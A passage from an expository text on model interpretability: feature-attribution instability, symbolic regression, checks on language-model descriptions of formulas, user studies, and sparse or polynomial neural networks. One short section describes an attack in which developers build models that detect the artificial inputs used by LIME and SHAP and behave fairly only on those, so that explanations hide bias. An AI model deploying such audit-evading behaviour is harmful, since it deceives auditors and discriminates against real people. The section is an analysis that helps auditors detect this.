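Some of this instability is unavoidable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear, meaning they carry largely the same information.

To prove this, suppose that income and the ratio of debt to income are interchangeable for predicting default. Training a model twice from different random starts can then produce one model that relies more on income and another that relies more on the ratio. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and the ratio first for the other. A stable ranking must give the same order for both models, and a complete ranking can't leave the two features tied, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

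Caraker and colleagues verified the proof with the proof checker Lean. They also surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They propose training at least 25 models and averaging the SHAP values, so that the order of two features flips less than 1% of the time. The drawback is that interchangeable features are then tied.

This result is sometimes a reason to distrust SHAP rankings, but it isn't a reason to prefer formulas, because the proof doesn't require the model to be a black box. The imbalance is greatest for the lasso, a method for fitting linear models that sets many coefficients to zero, because it can give one of two interchangeable features all the weight and the other none. Genetic programming can likewise return a formula that uses income on one run and a formula that uses the ratio on the next. In each case, an explanation can be entirely faithful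 to its model without showing which feature matters in other, equally good models.

### Explanations that hide bias

Some explanations are designed to mislead. Tan, Hooker and colleagues, in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, cite an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built black boxes with biased outputs and innocent-looking explanations. LIME and some versions of SHAP run artificial cases through the model, so a dishonest developer can include a test that detects these cases, then apply a fair rule to them and a biased one to real people. Other researchers have disguised unfair black boxes by approximating them with transparent models that look fair.

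A trick like Slack's would be hard to hide in a published formula, because the formula would have to include the test for artificial cases. A lender could still publish one formula and use another, but a customer who knew their own data and score could catch this by redoing the calculation. Publishing the formula doesn't prevent subtler discrimination, such as using a postcode as a stand-in for race.

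### Derivatives and plots of formulas

Formulas need explanations too, and calculus supplies some of them. The partial derivatives of (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) are:

with respect to x₁: 5 / cos(x₂ − 3.14)

with respect to x₂: (5x₁ + 1) sin(x₂ − 3.14) / cos²(x₂ − 3.14)

The derivative for x₁ is simpler than the original formula and shows that the effect of x₁ depends only on x₂. The derivative for x₂ is more complicated than the original formula. When x₁ is 8, the derivative for x₂ is about 0.07 at x₂ = 6.28 and more than 900 at x₂ = 4.5, so a reader who saw only the value at 6.28 would think that x₂ hardly matters.

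Software can calculate exact derivatives of most neural networks as well, but only one point at a time. A short formula has the advantage that its derivative is also a formula, which covers every point.

Plots can help readers who dislike algebra. A partial dependence plot sets one feature to the same value in every case, averages the predictions, and shows how the average changes as that value changes. For the four-term polynomial, with inputs from 0 to 10, the plot for x₁ is a single rising line, which hides the interaction with x₂. Tan and colleagues explain that no single set of one-feature effects can fully describe a model with interactions, and that different methods divide the interactions differently. Someone with the formula can at least see the product x₁x₂ and know that one line can't fully describe the effect of x₁.

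### A benchmark on physics formulas

Aldeia and de França (2024), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, tested explanation methods on 100 physics equations. They generated noise-free data from each equation and fitted ten kinds of model, from linear regression to neural networks. Two of the ten, Operon and ITEA, were symbolic regression programs; ITEA searches for interaction-transformation formulas. The researchers then applied each explanation method to both the fitted model and the true equation, and measured how far the two explanations differed.

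The evolved formulas were the most accurate models. The linear models and the single decision tree, which people usually consider the most interpretable, were the least accurate. With every explanation method except LIME, explanations of the evolved formulas were also the closest to explanations of the true equations. LIME's errors were similar for all kinds of model. Calculating the partial derivatives for a case took about a twentieth as long as calculating SHAP values.

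Most of these formulas weren't easy to read. Operon's had a median of 50 nodes and ITEA's had 100, and the two programs together recovered only about 42% of the equations exactly. The benchmark therefore supports using formulas that can be explained well, even if nobody can understand them by reading them. However, the conditions were favourable, because the data had no noise and ITEA could write almost half of the equations in its restricted form.

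The researchers also tried four harder artificial functions. One was 6.87 + 11cos(7.23x³), with four irrelevant variables in the data. A typical formula from ITEA was a sum of nine cosines that used all five variables, beginning with:

−0.308 cos(xw⁴ / (yz³v⁴))

At some points, the formula's derivative was zero with respect to x and large with respect to one or two irrelevant variables. These derivatives described the formula exactly but would have badly misled anyone trying to learn about the data. Aldeia and de França note that people would discard such an inaccurate model in practice.

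Accuracy doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. On another of the four functions, ITEA's formulas had almost no error, but their SHAP values had a typical similarity of −0.61 to the true function's, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite.

### Putting a formula into words

Language models can describe a formula in ordinary English, but they tend to round coefficients and leave out interactions. *Evolving Explanations* (Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler, 2026) presents a test to catch such errors. One language model describes a formula in words, and another tries to rebuild the formula from the description alone. A program then compares the outputs of the two formulas at 200 random points. The description passes if they never differ by more than 2% of the target's standard deviation.

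The explainer begins with a very general description. Whenever a description fails, the explainer writes a more detailed one, up to five levels.

| Level | What the explainer has to describe | Share of all passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The overall trend | 4.8% |
| 1 | Each term and its direction | 63.3% |
| 2 | The relative size of the effects | 15.7% |
| 3 | Curves and interactions | 11.0% |
| 4 | The full mathematics, term by term | 5.2% |

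The researchers used PySR to fit ten formulas to each of five data sets and ran the test five times on each formula. Of the 250 runs, 84.0% passed.

| Data | R² of the formulas | Nodes | Runs passed | Median level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.40–0.45 | 9–13 | 80% | 1 |
| Friedman #1 | 0.70–0.79 | 12–17 | 62% | 2 |
| Friedman #2 | 0.997 | 3 | 100% | 1 |
| Synthetic polynomial | 0.990 | 7 | 88% | 2 |
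| Synthetic trigonometric | 0.12–0.30 | 5–17 | 90% | 1 |

Larger formulas needed somewhat more detailed descriptions, but the correlation was only 0.28, so size accounted for about 8% of the variation in the level needed. The correlation may be weak partly because the formulas were all small, with 3 to 17 nodes, compared with medians of 50 and 100 in the physics benchmark. The 250 runs also covered at most 32 different formulas, because PySR found the same formula every time on two of the data sets.

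Chance also mattered a lot. On four of the five data sets, the level varied more between repeated attempts at the same formula than between formulas. Two of those four are less informative because they had only one formula, so there was no variation between formulas to compare.

### Does passing the test show understanding?

Most of the passing descriptions were probably restatements of the formula. At level 1, the explainer only has to name the terms and say whether each one raises or lowers the output. "The output rises with x₁ and falls with x₂" fits infinitely many formulas, so no validator could use it to rebuild a particular one to within 2%. The passing descriptions of the diabetes formulas must nearly always have included the coefficients, although these aren't required at level 1.

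The test doesn't penalise copying the formula. The explainer could pass by writing "multiply x₁ by x₂", even if the reader needed help because they didn't understand the multiplication. Rudin's argument also implies that any description matching the formula everywhere could replace it, and is therefore the same formula in a different notation.

A helpful description can also fail because it doesn't contain enough numbers to rebuild the formula. For the four-term polynomial, one might write that increasing x₁ raises the output when x₂ is above 3.75 and lowers it when x₂ is below 3.75. This is true and probably the most useful thing to know about x₁.

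The test also has technical weaknesses. The explainer and the validator were the same language model, Llama 3 8B, with different instructions. If a description was vague, the validator might have filled the gap as the explainer intended, where a person would have guessed differently. When the validator failed, it could get a second attempt with its wrong formula and the size of its error, help an ordinary reader wouldn't have. And if two formulas differ only in a region covering 1% of the inputs, 200 random points will miss the difference about 13% of the time. Comparing the formulas algebraically would often avoid this problem.

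A faithful description can also be a description of the wrong formula. The data in Friedman #2 come from:

√(x₀² + (x₁x₂ − 1/(x₁x₃))²)

PySR always returned x₁x₂, which has an R² of 0.997, and all 50 descriptions of it passed. A reader would conclude that x₀ has no effect. But if x₀ is 100 and x₂ is 0, the short formula gives 0 while the true output is at least 100. Mayrhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the short formula discards structure that an expert would find meaningful. On the trigonometric data, 90% of the descriptions passed even though the formulas hardly fitted the data.

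The researchers did not test whether people understood any of the descriptions, and they leave this to future work. Their method is still worth using as a filter. It rejected the descriptions in 16% of runs at every level of detail, and without such a check, a fluent but false description could easily have reached a reader.

### Professionals with formulas and black boxes

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches in a pair of studies with 168 participants each. People who worked in schools used models that predicted whether a student would fail, and people who worked in property used models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000.

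Each participant used one interpretable model, either a linear formula or a decision tree, and one black box. The black box was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and some participants also saw a SHAP chart for it. For each model, participants predicted its output for one student or house and then named the feature most important to the model overall.

Neither study found a statistically significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes on either task, but participants in both rated the interpretable models as more confusing. In the school study, 41 of the 77 people who saw the linear formula rated it high for confusion, compared with 14 of the 69 who saw the black box without SHAP.

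The overall comparison hides a large difference between the two interpretable models, which is clear from the answers about the most important feature:

| Model | Correct in the school study | Correct in the housing study |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 94% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 78% | 39% at most |
| Black box | 87% | 63% |
| Black box with SHAP | 96% | 85% |

The linear formula did about as well as the black box with SHAP on this task, and better than the black box alone. The decision tree did worst, partly because many people picked the feature at the top of the tree, whether or not it was the most important.

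These studies suggest that a formula adds little when people can answer from a list of important features or from what they already know. They don't show that people understood the black boxes. In the first task, someone who works in a school could guess, without knowing anything about the model, that a student with poor grades would fail. In the second, everyone could read the answer off the screen, which showed how important each feature was to the model. Nobody had to say how the output would change if an input changed, which is where a formula should help most.

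In Dubey and colleagues' bird experiment, people did somewhat better with the polynomial than with a neural network explained by LIME, but they saw only selected terms of the polynomial.

A more faithful explanation isn't always more useful to people. Tan and colleagues approximated black boxes with sums of one-feature curves and with decision trees. The trees tended to be more accurate approximations, but machine-learning practitioners made better use of the curves, partly because they found large trees overwhelming.

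### True explanations that people read too much into

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested explanations that were certain to be faithful because they described a logistic regression and a decision tree directly. For each explanation, the 200 participants judged one statement about something it showed and another about something it didn't cover. For example, a list of the smallest changes that would reverse a decision doesn't show which features matter most to the model, though people may think it does.

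People understood feature importance and plots of the model's decisions best, but these were also the explanations they most often read too much into. Those who did so were more confident than those who recognised the limits. Descriptions of the model's structure were harder to understand but less misleading. This modestly supports showing people the model itself, which may leave them less to guess at.

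### Language models in place of human readers

Experiments with people are expensive, so some researchers now test explanations on language models instead. They give the language model examples of a classifier's predictions, with explanations, and have it predict what the classifier will do with new texts. If the explanations raise its score, the researchers count them as useful. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* found two ways this can go wrong.

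A language model may ignore the explanations and classify the texts itself. By design, the classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a reader who always gave the true answer would score 0.5 at predicting the classifier's answers. But language models given only the task description and class names, with no explanations, scored above 0.7 on several data sets. They must therefore have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

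Adding explanations raised the scores only slightly for three of the four language models and lowered them for the fourth. In one test, the classifier had to use short biographies to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One explanation method described the concept for dentists with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", and another used "Scholarship" and "Professor". Both led to an average score of 0.712.

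Researchers can block this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0". But an explanation can then score well just by revealing which name belongs to which label. To demonstrate this, the researchers used a dummy explanation that was just the class name, such as "surgeon". It got the highest score, although it contained no information about how the classifier works.

The test by Mayrhuber and colleagues is less vulnerable to the first shortcut, because a validator can't guess the coefficients of an unfamiliar formula from general knowledge. It is very vulnerable to the second, because copying the formula into the description gives away the answer. The paper on simulatability recommends including a baseline that leaks the answer on purpose, which here would be the formula itself. If that baseline scores as well as the best description, the test can't distinguish explaining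 a formula from repeating it.

### What an exact check can settle

One explanation of the four-term polynomial is that x₁ lowers the output whenever x₂ is below 3.75. This is true without exception, because adding one unit to x₁ changes the output by 0.4x₂ − 1.5, which is negative for every x₂ below 3.75. If the same function were inside a black box, an auditor could test thousands of cases without finding an exception, but that wouldn't prove there were none. People can also use the formula to settle disputes between explanation methods. Anyone can recalculate the four different answers for x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 2 and see that they answer different questions.

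This advantage is more limited than understanding the formula. It requires the owner to publish the formula and the reader, or someone the reader trusts, to be able to do the algebra. Software can fail at that algebra when the formula is long.

Checking an explanation against the formula shows only whether the two match. A language model might accurately describe the mistaken breathing-rate rule in the formula for emergency patients, and its description would pass the check. To find the mistake, a reader needs the published CART scoring table.

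## Does writing a neural network as a formula make it understandable?

Writing a neural network as a formula doesn't by itself make it understandable, because every trained network is already an explicit formula. Rewriting it helps only if the reader then has fewer or more familiar things to keep in mind. Some methods achieve this for small networks, but none does for an entire large network.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units might be:

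y = 0.6 tanh(0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂) − 0.3 tanh(0.8x₁ − 0.2x₂) + 0.1

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a fixed function to it, here the S-shaped tanh. A network that recognises handwritten digits can use the same kind of formula, but an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs. With 100 hidden units and ten outputs, the formula contains 79,510 adjustable numbers.

### Networks that multiply

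Replacing tanh with multiplication turns the whole network into a polynomial, which looks more familiar. Each hidden unit then computes two weighted sums and multiplies them, for example:

(x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ − x₂) = 3x₁² + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₂²

This is a quadratic, so if a second layer multiplies sums of such quadratics, its outputs have degree 4. Each further layer doubles the degree, so L layers give degree 2^L. The table gives the number of possible terms for 784 inputs, including the constant and lower-degree terms that appear if the layers also add constants.

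| Layers | Degree | Possible terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 308,505 |
| 2 | 4 | about 16 billion |
| 3 | 8 | about 4 billion billion |

Even in the quadratic, the effect of one pixel depends on 785 coefficients. Expanding the network into a polynomial makes it harder to read, because the polynomial is much larger than the network. For example, a single hidden unit that multiplies two weighted sums of 784 inputs has 1,568 weights, but multiplying out the sums gives up to 307,720 terms, all built from those same weights.

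### Converting a trained network into a polynomial

Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2021), in *NN2Poly*, start with an ordinary trained network and look for a polynomial that gives nearly the same outputs. They replace each bending curve with a Taylor expansion, which is a polynomial that matches the curve closely near zero. For tanh(u), the simplest useful version is u − u³/3. Applied to the first hidden unit of the small network above, it gives:

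tanh(0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂) ≈ 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.042x₁³ − 0.125x₁²x₂ − 0.125x₁x₂² − 0.042x₂³

The program does this for every unit in a layer, combines the polynomials using the next layer's weights, and substitutes the results into that layer's expansions. With third-degree expansions, four hidden layers would produce a polynomial of degree 3⁴ = 81. Morala and colleagues therefore discard all terms above a chosen degree, which is at most 3 in their examples.

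The expansion is inaccurate far from zero. At u = 3, tanh is almost 1, but u − u³/3 gives −6. To keep u small, the researchers scale the inputs to lie between −1 and 1 and constrain the weights during training. In their demonstration, the constrained network learned more slowly than the unconstrained one, but the polynomial matched it closely. The polynomial did not closely match the unconstrained network, so NN2Poly is of limited use for a network that was trained without conversion in mind.

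In their paper on the *nn2poly* software, Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2024) call polynomials inherently interpretable because of their coefficients. Their best evidence comes from data simulated from the formula 4x₁ − 3x₂x₃ plus noise. They trained ten networks on the data, each with three hidden layers of 100 units, then converted the networks to polynomials and averaged them. The two largest coefficients belonged to x₁ and x₂x₃. In this case, the conversion reduces what a reader has to consider from thousands of weights to two terms.

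The examples with real data are less convincing. One network was used to classify forest into seven types from 54 features of the land, and the conversion produced a separate polynomial for each type.

| Highest degree | Terms for each forest type | Cases where polynomials and network agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 99.3% |
| 2 | 1,540 | 99.3% |
| 3 | 29,260 | 95.3% |

The researchers sensibly chose the version with 55 terms, which is a linear model for each forest type. The conversion had shown that the network behaved almost exactly like a set of linear models, so someone could have fitted those in the first place. Together, the linear models still have 385 coefficients, and the researchers plot only the ten largest for each type.

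Reading these coefficients one at a time is also risky, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the seven scores. Adding five times the elevation to every score would raise all seven elevation coefficients, and could turn a negative one positive, without changing any prediction. The elevation coefficient for aspen forest was negative, which Morala and colleagues consider wrong because aspen grows on high plains and mountains. They conclude that the method exposed something the network had failed to learn. The network had learned little about aspen, since it never predicted it, but the sign of the coefficient doesn't show this.

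### Splitting a quadratic into patterns

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study layers that multiply two weighted sums, known as bilinear layers, but they don't expand them into separate terms. They rely on a theorem of linear algebra by which any combination of squares and products can be rewritten as a combination of squares alone. For the product in the polynomial 0.4x₁x₂ − 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ + 1, this gives:

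0.4x₁x₂ = 0.1(x₁ + x₂)² − 0.1(x₁ − x₂)²

The new version is longer and no clearer with two variables. For an image with 784 pixels, each bracket contains a weight for every pixel, so a reader can display the weights as a picture. This pattern of weights is called an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue determines how strongly it counts for or against an output. The layer in effect measures how well an image matches each pattern, squares the result, multiplies it by the eigenvalue and adds everything up. The rewriting is exact and removes the products between different patterns, so a reader can study each pattern separately and ignore those with eigenvalues near zero.

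The researchers tried this on networks with a single bilinear layer that classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothes. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive patterns responded to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two responded to the bottom part. Each digit had 512 patterns, but keeping only a handful reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. A reader could therefore study a few recognisable pictures instead of hundreds of thousands of possible pairs of pixels.

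The pictures also helped the researchers predict mistakes. In a network trained without added noise, some patterns put weight on pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely reach. The researchers used this weakness, which they found from the weights alone, to make the network misread digits by changing only those pixels.

This is much harder for a language model, because the inputs to its inner layers aren't pictures. Pearce and colleagues had to use sparse autoencoders to name the inputs and outputs. Sparse autoencoders are a post-hoc method that describes each internal state of a network as a combination of a few features. In a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on children's stories, they found a mechanism that reverses the sentiment of the expected next word after a negation such as "not". They say they cherry-picked this example. The two strongest patterns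 had a correlation of 0.76 with the feature's activity when it was active, so they accounted for about 58% of the variation.

The researchers also tested models with 162 million and 335 million parameters, but only to check whether a few patterns could approximate each feature, and found that they usually could. A model with 1.1 billion parameters could be switched to bilinear layers with some extra training and a small loss of performance, but nobody interpreted the resulting model. The method also explains only one layer at a time. Stacking layers brings back the high-degree terms, and language models also have attention layers in between, which aren't polynomials.

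### Networks of learned curves

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, has no fixed bending curve. It learns a separate curve for each connection, and its units only add. The name refers to a theorem which, as *Symbolic–KAN* (2026) explains, states that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded range can be built from functions of one variable and addition. *KAN* (2024) gives this example:

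exp(sin(πx₁) + x₂²)

A KAN needs three curves for this function. A sine wave transforms x₁, a parabola transforms x₂, and an exponential curve transforms the sum of the two results. In practice, nobody knows the right shape of the network in advance, so the user starts with one that is too large, penalises unnecessary connections during training and prunes the weakest ones afterwards. If a remaining curve looks like a cosine or a logarithm, the user can replace it with that function, after fitting shifts and scales for its input and output. Once every remaining curve has been replaced this way, the network is an ordinary formula.

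When pruning leaves only three curves with familiar names, the reader clearly has less to think about. But the theorem guarantees only that suitable curves exist, and they may be far too jagged to have a name. In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Bagrow and Bongard (2025) measure how closely short expressions fit the learned curves. They introduce named functions during training, which generally produced closer fits and often a far smaller network. *Symbolic–KAN* also builds named functions into the network. Both methods address a weakness of the original procedure, in which the user tries to recognise the curves only after training.

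A more basic objection is that the curves in a KAN can be readable without meaning anything individually. For positive inputs, the product of two variables can be written in both of these ways:

x₁x₂ = exp(ln x₁ + ln x₂)

x₁x₂ = 0.25(x₁ + x₂)² − 0.25(x₁ − x₂)²

One KAN would contain two logarithms and an exponential, and the other would contain four straight lines and two parabolas. They compute the same function, so a reader cannot learn anything about the data from the logarithms or the parabolas. A KAN with one layer avoids this problem because it is an additive model like the one the German doctors reviewed. A KAN with ten inputs, five hidden units and one output has 55 curves before pruning, and the last five act on sums of the others. Most people could look at all 55 and still not know what happens when x₁ rises.

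### Language models with most of their weights removed

Writing a neural network as a formula doesn't change its number of weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reduced that number by training small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each zero weight removes a term from the formula, so this method applies Rudin's preference for few terms to a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

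The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well.

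The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. Most people could follow this circuit with a diagram, but not the full formula.

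A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers understood this mechanism well enough to predict that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. When they tested the complete model, it did fail on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

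But the diagrams leave a lot out. The simplified drawing of the bracket circuit shows four connections, but the circuit's main components have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts omitted from the drawing have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, and each took about a day's work. They expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large.

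A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of comparable ability, both to train and to run. The researchers consider it infeasible to build the most capable models this way and hope instead to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020. They had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and this was still a challenge in November 2026, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

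### Do the small circuits show what the model does?

A small circuit can be easy to understand and still misrepresent the model. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with sparse models trained on simple stories and again found that they usually had smaller circuits. Drori then invented a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes performed this task with over 95% accuracy, although there was no reason for the model to learn it. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about ten nodes.

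In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by using the second name and outputting the opposite pronoun. Many of the circuits did this, and they failed when both names had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those same-gender sentences, so it must have been using a different method.

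Drori blames the method of searching for circuits, not sparse training. A search that can delete any combination of parts can find one that leaves errors that happen to cancel out. Drori also replaced deleted parts with zeros, whereas OpenAI used averages, and this gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. OpenAI's bracket circuit is better supported because it led to a correct prediction about the complete model.

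Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without choosing a task. They delete one weight, record where the model's predictions change, and ask a language model for a short rule that describes those places. They accept the rule only if it also works reliably on new text.

| Model | Sampled nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
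|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 15% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense general model | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps by this measure, but 85% of the sampled weights in the best model still had no reliable rule. A rule also describes only where a weight matters, such as near verbs of speaking, and not what the weight contributes there. Someone who learned the rules for thousands of weights would still have to work out how those weights combine.

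### Limiting what is active at one time

To understand a single prediction, a reader can ignore the parts of the formula that equal zero. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) therefore limits how many neurons can be active at once instead of how many weights the model has. In its model of children's stories, each of the five layers has 8,192 neurons in its main processing block, of which at most eight are active for any one word or part of a word.

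For the sentence "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give the next word, "eat", at least 95% of its original probability. Across 15 other examples, the median was 12 neurons. This makes individual predictions easier to follow, like a single path through a large decision tree. But another sentence may involve 12 different neurons, so following one prediction teaches the reader little about the model as a whole. With those 11 neurons removed, "eat" still had about a fifth of its original probability, so other neurons could partly produce the same prediction.

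Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters and a layer of more than 33,000 named concepts just before the output. The score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from these concepts and an unnamed remainder. Users can strengthen or suppress a concept and see how the text changes. On average, the model came within about 10% of the benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the design seems to reduce ability only modestly.

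Only the last step of the calculation is a readable sum. The concept layer holds 4% of the parameters, and a large transformer computes how active each concept is. A user might learn that a concept such as "medical advice" raised the score of a word, but not why the transformer activated that concept. The last step is essentially a linear model with tens of thousands of features. A user can look up one contribution or the few largest, but nobody could keep the whole sum in mind.
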